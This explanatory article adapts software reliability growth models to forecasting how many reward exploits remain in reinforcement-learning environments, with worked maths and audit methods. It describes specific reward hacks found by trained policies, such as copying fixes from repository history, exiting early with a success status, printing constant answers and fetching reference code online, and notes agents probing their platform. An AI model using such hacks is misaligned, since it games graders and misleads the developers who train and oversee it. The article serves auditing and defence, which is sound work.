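# Software reliability growth models fitted to reward-exploit discovery curves

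## Reward exploits and the idea of reliability growth

Software reliability growth models are statistical models that use the times at which testers found earlier faults in a program to estimate how many remain and how soon the next will appear. Engineers developed them in the 1970s, largely to decide how much more testing a program needed. A similar problem has since arisen in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by giving it tasks and rewarding good results. The software that sets and scores the tasks has faults, and some of them let a model earn reward without doing the work. Developers find and repair these faults one at a time, often during training. If the discoveries follow a pattern like that in software testing, reliability growth models could forecast how many faults are left. The main reason to doubt this is that the model being trained takes the place of the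 tester, and it becomes more capable as training goes on.

### Environments, graders and exploits

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure called the *grader* assigns a reward to the result, and an update to the model's weights makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely on later attempts. The model being trained is usually called the *policy*, and one complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*. The *environment* consists of the tasks, the tools available for them, and the grader.

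Bug-fixing environments are a simple example. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), builders usually collect pairs of a reported issue and its fix from public code repositories, return the repository to an earlier state, and give the policy the issue description. They compute the reward by running hidden tests on the policy's submission. These tests fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. Passing them is only a proxy for a correct fix. A policy can also pass by writing code that handles only the tested inputs, making the program exit early with a success status, or recovering the original fix from material the builder left in the repository.

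A *reward exploit*, or "reward hack", is a way to earn reward in a training environment without doing the intended task. Reward exploits predate language-model training. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race.

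### What an environment's builder wants to know

A builder who has just patched an exploit wants to know how many more there are and how soon the next one will be found. Software engineers have long asked nearly the same questions about software failures. Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, lists among them how many failures to expect over some future period and what the failure rate will be after a given amount of further debugging.

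Knowing how many exploits remain would help a builder decide when to launch a training run and how often to audit it. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model across 147 environments. They audited the environments before launch and every one to three days during training, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some of those fixes repaired crashes or impossible tasks, so 305 is not a count of exploits. They might have delayed the launch if they had known that many exploits remained, and they could have audited less often once they knew that few did.

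The harm from a missed exploit can go beyond a wasted training run. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whom Zarov and colleagues cite, found that models which learned reward hacks in real coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly, including by sabotage. An audit that finds no exploits does not show that an environment has none, because a weak search would also find nothing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats its measured exploit rates as lower bounds because some exploits may have escaped detection. It also cautions that hardening an environment reduces the exploits observed so far, while better models may find subtler ones.

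### Why lengthening gaps carry information

Reliability engineers distinguish a *failure*, in which a program visibly does the wrong thing, from a *fault*, the defect in the code that caused it. When programmers correct each fault after it has caused a failure, and introduce no new ones, failures become less frequent. Engineers call this improvement "reliability growth".

*Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) gives an illustrative table of such data, with 24 failures over 70.7 hours. The first eight failures took 15.7 hours, the next eight took 16.2 and the last eight took 38.8. The gaps between failures grew overall, but unevenly. The thirteenth failure came only 0.9 hours after the twelfth, a shorter gap than most of the early ones. The first sixteen failures alone show almost no reliability growth.

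Testers can get a rough idea of how many faults remain from how quickly the gaps between failures lengthen. Suppose a program contains ten faults, all equally easy to trigger, and is tested at a steady rate. Fixing five of them halves the failure rate, so the average gap doubles. If the program had contained a hundred faults, fixing five would have lengthened the average gap by only about 5 percent. An estimate based on only five faults would be very uncertain, since individual gaps vary by more than 5 percent by chance alone. Real faults also differ in how easy they are to trigger, which later models allow for.

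All of this depends on the testing staying the same. If half the testers stop work, the gaps between failures also double, but that is not evidence that the program has improved. Lyu therefore limits the use of a fitted curve to cases where testing or operation does not change radically afterwards. Miller gives a more exact condition. If the program is used randomly and uniformly over time, and fixes are immediate and perfect, the failure rate must keep falling, by smaller and smaller amounts. Without that condition, a growth model may still fit past data, but there is much less reason to expect it to fit future data.

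### From program faults to security vulnerabilities

Reliability growth modelling came to software from hardware, where Lyu traces it to a 1956 model by Northrop Aircraft for systems whose engineers kept correcting the design. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) dates the first software model to Hudson in 1967. Jelinski and Moranda (1972) were among the earliest to publish one, in *Software reliability Research*. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) summarises their model, which gives a program a fixed number of faults, each equally likely to cause a failure. Modellers at first measured time by the calendar, so a week in which nobody ran the program counted as much as a week of heavy use. *A theory of software reliability and its application* (Musa, 1975) instead used execution time, the processor time spent running the program, and estimated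 the current mean time to failure and the number of errors remaining from the intervals between failures. *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (Goel and Okumoto, 1979) then treated the failure count as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, a stream of random events whose average rate changes over time. Security researchers took up the models in the 2000s. Eric Rescorla applied them to a public vulnerability database and found no clear sign of reliability growth. *Software Security Growth Modeling* (Ozment, 2005) questioned the data behind that result and fitted seven models to 54 months of vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD 2.2, with mixed success.

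### Carrying the terms over

Applying reliability growth to reward exploits extends the idea further. Zarov and colleagues already describe their environments as "part of the system under test", and the other terms of software testing have fairly natural counterparts here.

| Software testing | Reinforcement learning | In the bug-fixing example |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Environment | Repository, issue description and hidden tests |
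| Fault | Exploitable flaw | The original fix is still in the repository's history |
| Failure | Rewarded exploit | A rollout copies that fix and earns full reward |
| Tester | Policy, or an auditor who searches for exploits | The model in training, or a reviewer of its rollouts |
| Debugging | Patching | The builder removes the later history |
| Execution time | Exposure, the amount of testing done | The number of rollouts |

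Growth models need testing to resemble actual use, and training runs meet this condition better than security testing does. Ozment points out that attackers often supply deliberately abnormal input, well outside ordinary use. In a training run, discovery and use happen in the same rollouts, because the policy that finds an exploit is also the one whose training the exploit would harm. Zarov and colleagues concluded that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", since many kinds of exploit were first found in rollouts rather than in code review. Using a separate auditor loses some of this advantage, because the auditor may find exploits that the policy would never have tried and miss others that the policy would.

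The mapping is weakest where the policy takes the role of the software tester. A tester reports a failure and moves on, but a policy that finds an exploit receives reward for it, and the next update makes the exploit more common. Since the policy doesn't report the exploit, someone else has to notice it, perhaps long after it first occurred. The date an exploit first earned reward can therefore be earlier than the date a person recognised it.

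The reward also affects what the policy tries next. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) used reinforcement learning agents to look for unwanted ways of scoring in the ice-hockey game NHL26. Its baseline was 20 independent training runs from different random starting points. Reinforcement learning seeks the most rewarding strategy, so if playtesters judged a run's strategy to be an exploit, they would have to repair the computer-controlled goalie before another run was likely to find a different strategy. A long period without new exploits does not necessarily mean that few remain, because one known, unpatched exploit may earn more reward than anything else the policy could try. A policy also becomes more capable during training, so it can begin to exploit old flaws that it could not reach before.

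Patching is a weaker match for debugging than the table suggests. The early models assume that a fix removes a fault completely and at once, but Zarov and colleagues found that closing one route often moved the exploit to another. After they removed later history from the repositories of one bug-fixing environment, 24 of 66 rollouts in an audit fetched the code or the fix from a public hosting site. Those rollouts averaged a reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. One could count this as a second exploit or as an imperfect repair of the first. Ozment had to decide whether to group vulnerabilities that researchers had found or fixed together. Grouping them gave 68 data points instead of 79, and only the grouped data passed the tests of fit for any of the seven models. The definition of "one exploit" will matter at least as much in reinforcement learning, where a single environment may yield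 far fewer distinct exploits.

### The nearest published work

No published study appears to have fitted a reliability growth model to the times at which reward exploits were discovered. A search of arXiv and the web in early December 2026 found none. The mapping above is therefore an analogy between two literatures, and any forecasts based on it have not been tested directly.

Some recent work forecasts when reward hacking will spread or how likely it is, rather than how many exploits remain undiscovered. *SimHack* (2026) starts from the usual cycle of detecting hacks, intervening and watching for new ones, and tries to predict before a training run whether and when hacking will become dominant. It finds that the timing varies even between repeated runs of the same training recipe. EleutherAI, a research group, has tried to estimate how likely a policy is to use an exploit while such behaviour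 is still rare. Its estimates early in training were orders of magnitude too low. The method also begins by training a copy of the model on exploits, so researchers must already have examples.

The mathematically closest work is *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which applies classical reliability theory to language-model agents. It sorts the steps in records of agent runs into a small number of states, such as planning or calling a tool. It then counts the moves between states to estimate the probability of each move, including moves into two end states, success and failure. The result is an absorbing Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and a run stops when it reaches an end state. The chain can be used to calculate the probability that an agent has succeeded within any given number of steps. In a test on simulated records from seven agent frameworks,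 with half of the data held out, the predicted and observed success curves differed by at most 0.053. The method has not yet been tested on raw records from the standard agent benchmarks.

The Goel–Okumoto curve appears in this work as a limiting case of a chain with a single working state. As the chance of success at each step becomes very small, the chance of failure becomes even smaller, and the run lengthens to compensate, the probability of success approaches $1 - e^{-c\Lambda}$. Here $\Lambda$ is the chance of success per step multiplied by a reference number of steps, and $c$ is the run length as a multiple of that number. The formula has the same shape as Goel and Okumoto's curve for the expected number of failures, except that it levels off at one. It describes a single event, the completion of a task, so there is no unknown number of faults to estimate.

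A short derivation, not in the paper, connects this result to exploits. Let the event be the discovery of one particular exploit, with the same small chance in every rollout. The probability that the exploit has been found then follows the same curve. Summing the curves for $N$ equally likely exploits gives an expected count that rises towards $N$, which is the Goel–Okumoto model with $N$ as the quantity to estimate. The derivation assumes stationarity, meaning that each undiscovered exploit keeps the same chance of discovery from one rollout to the next. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* makes a similar assumption about an agent's steps and checks it against the records before relying on the chain. The assumption is much harder to defend for a policy in training, because every update changes the model searching for exploits.

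## Turning audit and training logs into a discovery curve

A reliability growth model is fitted to a discovery curve, which plots the cumulative number of distinct exploits found against exposure. Training systems produce rollouts with rewards attached, and the curve has to be built from these. Most rollouts contain no exploit, and many of the rest repeat one already found. To build the curve, someone has to detect suspicious rollouts, confirm what happened in them, decide which exploits are new, and record how much testing had taken place when each one first occurred. The choices made at each step can change the shape of the curve and therefore the forecast.

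### Detecting and confirming an exploit

To detect reward exploits in the Avalon-M1 training run, Zarov and colleagues audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions (roughly, rollouts) per round. For each session, they extracted a record of the tool results, the errors and why it ended.

The auditors then ran four kinds of check. Two were mainly for malfunctions, such as sessions with more than one final result or environments that crashed often. A third searched for telltale actions, including reads of grader files, version-control commands that reached beyond the task's starting point, and downloads from code-hosting sites. The last searched for large clusters of sessions with identical scores, which usually mean that a constant answer earns that score. In an environment that asked for a WebAssembly interpreter, 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly 28.74, the score for printing "error" whatever the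 input. They also took the three best sessions in each environment and rebuilt the submitted work from its edit history to see what it did.

The search for telltale actions can find only the kinds of exploit that someone has thought of. The score checks can find unfamiliar ones, but both methods could miss an exploit that earns a middling, variable score. The curve therefore counts only detected exploits, and the policy may have used more.

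A flag also needs confirming. In 25 Avalon-M1 environments, agents probed the platform itself, for example by trying to kill the process that ran their commands. This behaviour is worrying, but it does not belong on the curve because it ended the agent's own session and was not a route to reward. Zarov and colleagues checked every finding against the raw event logs before acting on it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open-weight coding model, describes a more automated process in which fixed rules and a language-model judge examine the commands, tool outputs and submitted solutions. The process removes confirmed hacks from the training data and can send suspicious cases for further review.

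Language-model judges are not always reliable enough for this. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a test in which one detected malicious patches to real software projects with only 55.4 percent accuracy. Its own audit confirms exploits on a bug-fixing benchmark by running them against the reference fix. For a second set of tasks, the audit could check only the strategy declared in the stored exploit files, so it gives a range instead of a single figure. A builder with only such files would have an upper and a lower discovery curve.

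According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers sometimes dismissed flawed environments as false positives after automated monitors had flagged them. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. That should improve the environments, but changing the standard partway through a log also changes the number of flaws recorded, even if the policy and the flaws stay the same.

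### Deciding whether an exploit is new

The next decision is what counts as one exploit. The invented log below lists six confirmed exploits in three bug-fixing environments, A, B and C. The last three columns give the running total under three ways of counting.

| Rollouts so far | Environment and task | Mechanism | Mechanisms | Tasks | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A, task 1 | Copies the fix from repository history | 1 | 1 | 1 |
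| 2,000 | A, task 2 | Copies the fix from repository history | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3,000 | B, task 1 | Copies the fix from repository history | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5,000 | A, task 1 | Exits early with a success status | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 8,000 | A, task 3 | Copies the fix from repository history | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 12,000 | C, task 1 | Copies the fix from repository history | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The log has two exploits if we count by mechanism, with none new in the last 7,000 rollouts, which suggests that few remain. It has five if we count by task, and two of those first appeared in the last 7,000 rollouts. The task count also leaves out the early exit, because task 1 in environment A was already on the list. The log has three exploits if we count by environment, and the most recent is the final entry.

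The counts can differ much more in real data. In one set of coding tasks in the Avalon-M1 run, 519 of the 2,698 tasks still had the finished implementation on a repository branch. This is one exploit when counted by mechanism or environment, but up to 519 when counted by task.

Security researchers have faced the same question. Ozment (2007), in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, asks whether a programmer who writes faulty code and copies it elsewhere has created one vulnerability or two. Ozment's preferred definition counts two, since each is a separate instance of the mistake. But the standard models require discoveries to be independent, and these two are not, because anyone who finds the first has a reason to look for the second. Ozment therefore suggests modelling "detection events", which are independent acts of detection that may each uncover several related vulnerabilities.

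A builder could count exploits in a similar way, once per mechanism per environment, since one patch often closes one mechanism in one environment. This gives four exploits in the invented log, at 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 12,000 rollouts. If an auditor finds a leak in one environment and then checks all the others for it, everything found in that sweep would be one detection event. How broadly to define a mechanism is a judgement. "Reads the answer from version control" could be one mechanism or several, depending on whether the policy restores an uncommitted change, reads later history or switches branch. The builder should settle this before looking at the curve, and should also decide how to record an exploit that appears because a patch closed another route.

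### First finds and repeats

Only the first occurrence of each exploit belongs on the curve. Software testers also find the same fault repeatedly, because repairs take time and several people may be testing at once. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, applied the models to several releases at Tandem Computers and estimated that 30 to 40 percent of problem reports were rediscoveries or not defects. Wood left these out of the main analysis, but models fitted to all the reports still worked reasonably well and could be used before the duplicates were sorted out.

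Counting every occurrence of an exploit as a failure is unlikely to work in reinforcement learning, because training makes a rewarded exploit more frequent. Suppose a policy uses an exploit in one rollout in 10,000, and training then raises the share to half. The first 10,000 rollouts contain about one occurrence, and a later 10,000 contain about 5,000. The failure rate would appear to have risen 5,000-fold, although the environment still has the same single flaw.

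Repeats of an exploit on other tasks are not independent either. The simulator in *SimHack* includes a term for how much reinforcing a hack on one task raises the chance of hacking on others. A count of hacked tasks can therefore rise because the policy is using one exploit on more tasks, even if the environments contain no other exploits.

Studies of reward hacking often record a point later than an exploit's first discovery. *SimHack* dates the onset of hacking to the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, mainly treat a model as reward hacking once responses that use the loophole outnumber correct ones. Both definitions are suitable for dating when an exploit takes over, but the policy may have found it much earlier.

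The *SimHack* logs, which are planned for release, could also supply first occurrences because they record 325 training runs step by step. However, they cover only two loopholes, one in each of two environments. They would show how much the discovery time of a single known exploit varies between runs, which is useful for estimating a per-exploit rate, but they would not give a discovery curve across many exploits.

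Repeats still matter for measuring exposure. Wood points out that an unrepaired defect can keep testers from reaching others, so test time accumulates with little actual testing. If half the rollouts in an environment repeat a known exploit, 10,000 rollouts may include only about 5,000 that could realistically reveal another. A builder who logs repeats separately can correct for this.

### Choosing a clock

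A curve also needs a measure of exposure for its horizontal axis, and Musa's case for execution time over calendar time is a useful guide. Lyu recounts that the best-fitting curve over calendar time differed from project to project. Musa attributed this to the use of calendar time, and argued that execution time was the best practical measure of the stress that testing puts on a program. Switching to execution time made the models simpler and their predictions better.

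Managers still needed dates, so Musa added a second model to convert execution time into calendar time. A builder could similarly forecast in rollouts, then convert to days by dividing by the number of rollouts planned per day.

Wood's results at Tandem support Musa. Wood measured testing effort by calendar time, number of test cases and processor time, and only processor time gave credible results. The number of test cases was a poor measure because the tests varied so much. Some suites ran 100 tests in an hour, while some individual tests took 24 hours and put much more stress on the software.

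A rollout is more like a test case than an hour of processor time, so counting rollouts can mislead unless they stay about the same length. In the Avalon-M1 run, rollouts could get longer because the time limit on each one rose from two hours at the start to just over five by step 200.

Training steps are a worse unit. The same run began with batches of 200 groups of 16 rollouts, or 3,200 rollouts per step, and later raised this to as many as 900 groups, or 14,400 rollouts. With the longer time limit as well, a step near the end could hold about eleven times as much rollout time as one at the start. On a curve plotted against steps, exploits would seem to be found faster late in training simply because each step contained more testing.

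Counting tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, accounts for the length of rollouts, but the number of actions per token can drift during training. The policy's reasoning became terser during the Avalon-M1 run, so a thousand tokens late in training probably covered more actions than a thousand early on. Most rollouts also involved several agents, which used some of their tokens to message each other.

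Audit rounds measure how often somebody looked, but one Avalon-M1 round could cover ten times as many sessions as another. Calendar days pass whether or not any training takes place. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, which on a calendar axis would look like a long period of testing that found no exploits.

The most practical clock is probably the number of rollouts, counted separately for each environment. Logging tokens and running time as well lets the builder check whether another clock changes the result. Effort is easier to measure from training logs than from vulnerability databases, because a training system records every rollout automatically. Ozment doubts that anyone will ever accurately measure the effort of outside security researchers, since their numbers, hours and skill all vary. The training system does not record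 how skilled the policy was during each rollout, however, and none of these clocks corrects for that.

Separate counts are necessary because environments are not sampled equally. The Avalon-M1 run sampled environments more often when their average reward had been changing quickly. A newly found exploit can raise the average reward, so the environment may be sampled more often after the discovery. Even within an environment, exposure covers only some of the tasks. The run used 30,509 distinct tasks out of more than 2.2 million available, and an exploit that works only on an unused task could not appear.

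### Grouped data and late detection

Auditors who look every few days may know only that an exploit first occurred somewhere between two rounds. Reliability engineers call this grouped data, and it is a fairly minor problem. Tandem's testers often saved up their reports until the end of the week, so Wood had reliable weekly counts but no reliable daily ones. When Wood assigned random times within each week and fitted the models again, the results were about the same. The Goel–Okumoto model can also be fitted directly to grouped counts, using the exposure at the start and end of each interval and the number of new exploits in between.

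Once auditors know what an exploit looks like, they can often search the rollouts stored in training logs for its earliest appearance. Software testers can rarely do this, because they don't keep a full record of every earlier run. The search will miss earlier versions of the exploit that looked different, so the exploit may have first occurred before the date the search gives, but not after it.

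Without such a search, delays distort the end of the curve. Ozment separates a vulnerability's discovery date from the dates of its report, public disclosure and patch. The discovery date is often unknown, so researchers use whichever later date they have. An exploit has a similar sequence of dates: the first rollout in which it earned reward, the first flag, the confirmation and the patch.

In Wood's data from Tandem, analysts had dealt with about half of the problem reports within one week and 90 percent within two. Suppose testers kept finding ten new defects every week. At the end of a week, analysts would have confirmed fewer than five of that week's ten, and between five and nine of the previous week's. The curve would seem to level off even though the discovery rate had not changed. This error is especially dangerous for a builder because it looks exactly like reliability growth. A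 simple precaution is to leave the most recent data out of the fit until the backlog has cleared.

Delays can also change during a run. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. It then froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. A discovery curve that dated exploits by when they were flagged would jump suddenly during such a review, even if the policy had found the exploits gradually over the preceding months.

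### Late arrivals and unfinished runs

Growth models usually assume that the program under test stays the same apart from repairs. The Avalon-M1 run broke this assumption by adding some environments partway through, as they became available. New environments bring new flaws, so the combined curve can turn upwards after it has begun to level off.

Wood had the same problem with code added during testing, and used a correction that Musa and colleagues had published. It shifts the discovery times to where they would have fallen had the new code been there from the start. Suppose testers found $D_1$ defects in the first $T_1$ hours, before the addition. A Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to the later data gives a total $a_2$ and a rate $b_2$. With all the code present from the beginning, the first $D_1$ defects would have taken about

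$$\tau = -\frac{1}{b_2}\ln\left(1-\frac{D_1}{a_2}\right)$$

hours, so every later discovery moves earlier by $T_1-\tau$. With 20 defects in the first 100 hours, a fitted total of 100 and a rate of 0.01 per hour, $\tau$ is about 22 hours and later discoveries move earlier by about 78. A similar formula adjusts the times of the first 20.

The log records which environment each rollout ran in, so a builder can usually avoid this by giving each environment its own clock, starting at zero when it joins the run. But an environment added late still starts with a more capable policy than the original environments did.

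Patches also change an environment. Ozment criticises studies that pooled vulnerabilities from successive versions of a program, because a new version can introduce flaws while removing old ones. The log should therefore record the environment's version with each find, including any change to its network access or blocking rules. *IQuest-Q1* uses detected hacks to write new blocking rules, so its environment can change after a find even if nobody edits the task.

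Rolling back the policy makes a clock based on training steps count some step numbers twice. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The discarded rollouts still tested the environments, so they belong in the exposure total, with a note recording the rollback.

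Every log also ends before all the exploits have been found. If the last find came at 12,000 rollouts and the log ends at 20,000, the 8,000 rollouts without a find are evidence that discoveries have slowed, and a fit that stops at the last find ignores that evidence. Statisticians call such data right-censored because the next event falls after the end of the record. *SimHack* treats runs in which hacking never became dominant as if it became dominant at the final step. This convention is workable for scoring predictions, but it would make an estimate of the average onset time too early.

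### What prevents a fit to Avalon-M1

Avalon-M1 looks like a promising source for a first discovery curve because it combined frequent audits with a long run and many environments. The table gives Zarov and colleagues' six categories of reward hack and, for each, the number of environment repositories in which they merged at least one fix.

| Category | Example | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | Feedback on a failed attempt named every hidden test | 60 |
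| Constant-answer floors | Printing "error" for every input earned 75 percent of the best honest score | 16 |
| Delegation | A server supposedly written in Rust launched one written in Python | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The finished code was still on a repository branch | 14 |
| Reward design | The reward grew with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Lookup tables | A compiler stored the correct outputs for the public test programs | 2 |

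Seven other categories cover faults in how the environments run and how they grade tasks. Among these, failures that ended sessions appeared in 49 repositories, and misgraded or broken tasks appeared in 34. The 305 fixes, in 114 repositories, span both groups of categories, and the report does not give the number that closed an exploit.

The table does not give that number either. Its six rows add up to 118, but a repository with three separate leaks counts once in the first row, and one with both a leak and a constant-answer floor counts in two rows. It follows only that between 60 and 114 repositories needed at least one fix for a reward hack. The largest category also does not separate flaws from exploits. It counts the 60 environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model, whether or not any rollout exploited the leak.

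A more serious obstacle is that the report gives no date, training step or rollout count for individual finds, and a web search in early December 2026 found no separate release of this data. Zarov and colleagues plan to publish hardened versions of popular open environments. The revision history, if included, would show when each patch was made, but not when the policy first used the exploit.

Totals cannot replace the dates, because many different curves can end at the same point. The batch sizes imply that the run used between 640,000 and 2.9 million rollouts, and a reliable count of exploits would give the curve's height at that point. But a final count of 100 could come from an initial pool of 105 exploits, nearly all found, or from a pool of 1,000, with 900 still undiscovered. If all exploits were equally easy to find and the policy's ability stayed the same, new finds would have almost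 stopped by the end in the first case, but would still be arriving at about 90 percent of their original rate in the second.

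## Models with a fixed pool of exploits: Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto

The two simplest reliability growth models treat an environment as a pool of exploits that testing gradually empties. The size of the pool is a fixed but unknown number in the Jelinski–Moranda model and a random number with an unknown average in the Goel–Okumoto model.

*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) lists both models for use in security testing, with vulnerabilities in place of ordinary errors. The restatement of the models for exploits below and the example of 24 finds followed by 12 are illustrations, not published results.

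### The Jelinski–Moranda model

Suppose an environment starts with $N$ exploits. Each undiscovered exploit has the same small chance $\phi$ of turning up in any given rollout, and the builder patches every exploit as soon as it appears. At the start, the chance that the next rollout reveals an exploit is about $N\phi$. After the first patch it is $(N-1)\phi$. While testers wait for the $i$-th find, $i-1$ exploits have gone, and the discovery intensity is

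$$\lambda_i=\phi\,(N-i+1).$$

This chance is the same for every rollout between finds, so the gap before the $i$-th find is very nearly exponentially distributed, with mean $1/\lambda_i$.

With 48 exploits and a per-exploit discovery rate of about 1 in 144,000 rollouts, the first discovery takes 3,000 rollouts on average. Once 36 exploits have been removed, the next discovery takes an average of 12,000 rollouts, and the wait for the last exploit averages 144,000. Finding the first 36 takes about 200,000 rollouts on average, while finding the final 12 takes about 450,000.

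*Function Based Nonlinear Least Squares and Application to Jelinski–Moranda Software Reliability Model* (Liu and Xu, 2011) sets out the assumptions behind this formula. The table restates them for exploits and splits some into separate assumptions.

| Assumption | In terms of exploits | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | The environment starts with $N$ exploits and gains no others | The builder adds tasks or tools during the run |
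| Independence | Finding one exploit does not change the chance of finding another | An auditor finds one leak and searches for similar ones |
| Equal rates | Every exploit has the same per-exploit rate | Printing a constant answer is easier than recovering a deleted file |
| Stationarity | The per-exploit rate never changes | The policy becomes more capable |
| Immediate removal | The builder patches each exploit before the next rollout | Patches wait for the next audit |
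| Perfect removal | Each patch closes one exploit and opens none | Blocking one route leads the policy to another |
| Representative testing | Exploits are as easy to find in testing as in the later use that the forecast covers | The auditor searches differently from the policy |

Exploits don't always have to be removed immediately. The curve counts only first finds, so a late patch distorts it only if repeats of the known exploit take up many of the rollouts.

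The assumption of equal rates is harder to accept. The model takes every fix to lower the failure rate by the same amount, but Littlewood and Sofer point out in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model* that even after a successful fix, nobody knows whether it removed a large fault or a small one. According to Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), the model does not match the available data sets, and people keep discussing it because it is simple and easy to explain. It is still worth working through because its difficulties in estimating $N$ also affect more realistic models.

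### Estimating the pool from the gaps

Let $t_1,\dots,t_n$ be the gaps, in rollouts, before each of the first $n$ finds. The likelihood is the probability density that the model assigns to these gaps, viewed as a function of the unknown $N$ and $\phi$:

$$L(N,\phi)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\phi\,(N-i+1)\,e^{-\phi\,(N-i+1)\,t_i}.$$

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the values that make this as large as possible. Setting the two derivatives of its logarithm to zero gives

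$$\phi=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(N-i+1)\,t_i},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N-i+1}=\frac{n}{N-\zeta},\qquad \zeta=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(i-1)\,t_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}t_i}.$$

The first equation divides the number of finds by the exploits' total exposure, which counts each rollout once for every exploit still undiscovered at the time. $N$ is the only unknown in the second equation, which has to be solved numerically.

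The second equation does not always have a solution. $\zeta$ is an average of the numbers $0,1,\dots,n-1$, weighted by the lengths of the gaps. As Spreij (1985), in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, explains, a finite estimate exists only if

$$\zeta>\frac{n-1}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is the value $\zeta$ would take if all the gaps were equal, so the later gaps must be longer overall than the earlier ones. Equivalently, a straight line fitted to the gaps in order must slope upwards (Littlewood and Sofer). If it does not, the likelihood keeps rising as $N$ grows, and the best estimate is an infinite pool of exploits that are each almost impossible to find.

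An example with three finds shows how fragile this estimate is. If the gaps are 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 rollouts, $\zeta$ is 1.33, above the threshold of 1, and the most likely whole number for $N$ is 3, so no exploits appear to remain. Swapping the last two gaps raises the most likely $N$ to 5. If the longest gap comes first, there is no finite estimate. Even in the original order, the likelihood of an infinite pool is 77 percent of the likelihood of a pool of 3.

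If the log continues for $u$ rollouts after the last find, the likelihood gains a factor $e^{-\phi(N-n)u}$, the probability that none of the remaining exploits appears in those rollouts. Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh treat this case, in which observation stops at a fixed exposure $T$, in *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem*. Their condition for a finite estimate is that the find times, each measured from the start of testing, add up to less than $T(n+1)/2$, which means the average find has to come in roughly the first half of the log.

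A builder should check the condition before trusting a fitting program, because the program can return a meaningless estimate. Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Parameter Estimation of Jelinski-Moranda Model Based on Weighted Nonlinear Least Squares*, found that an earlier fit had estimated $N$ as 41,040,708 from 12 failures, although the likelihood for those failures peaks at an $N$ below 20.

### The Goel–Okumoto model

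Goel and Okumoto start from the average curve instead of the individual gaps. Let $m(t)$ be the expected number of exploits found after $t$ rollouts, and let $a$ be the number expected after unlimited testing. The model assumes that the expected number of finds in a short stretch of testing is proportional to the expected number still undiscovered:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=b\,\bigl(a-m(t)\bigr),\qquad m(0)=0.$$

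The constant $b$ is the per-exploit rate and plays the same part as $\phi$. Solving the equation gives the curve, and two other quantities follow from it:

$$m(t)=a\,(1-e^{-bt}),\qquad \lambda(t)=ab\,e^{-bt},\qquad a-m(t)=a\,e^{-bt}.$$

These are the expected number of exploits found so far, the discovery intensity, and the expected number of exploits remaining. The last two fall in proportion to each other.

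The model also predicts how far real counts should scatter around the curve. The number of exploits found between exposures $s$ and $t$ has a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent rare events, with mean $m(t)-m(s)$. Counts in non-overlapping intervals are independent.

The Jelinski–Moranda model fixes $N$ at one value, so finding more exploits early leaves fewer to find later. It becomes the Goel–Okumoto model if $N$ is instead drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $a$ before testing begins. Many early finds still leave fewer of the original exploits, but they are also evidence that the pool was larger than average to start with. For a Poisson-distributed $N$ these two effects cancel exactly, so the numbers of exploits found in separate periods are independent.

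*E-Notes on Software Reliability Engineering* observes that one record of failures is not enough to tell the models apart, even though the intensity drops in steps in Jelinski–Moranda and falls smoothly in Goel–Okumoto. Their estimates have different meanings, however. In Jelinski–Moranda, $N$ is the number of exploits in this particular environment, while in Goel–Okumoto, $a$ is the average number over many environments that the same process might have produced, of which the builder has seen one.

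Finkelstein and colleagues prove that under Jelinski–Moranda the estimate of $N$ converges to the true value as testing continues without limit. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) shows that the Goel–Okumoto estimates are not guaranteed to converge in this way, because even unlimited testing uncovers only the exploits in one environment. Their number is a single draw from a Poisson distribution, which is not enough to determine the distribution's mean. This matters little to a builder with a single environment, who wants to know how many exploits that environment still has.

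If the log gives the exact exposure of each find and ends at $T$, the Goel–Okumoto estimates solve

$$a=\frac{n}{1-e^{-bT}},\qquad \bar t=\frac{1}{b}-\frac{T}{e^{bT}-1},$$

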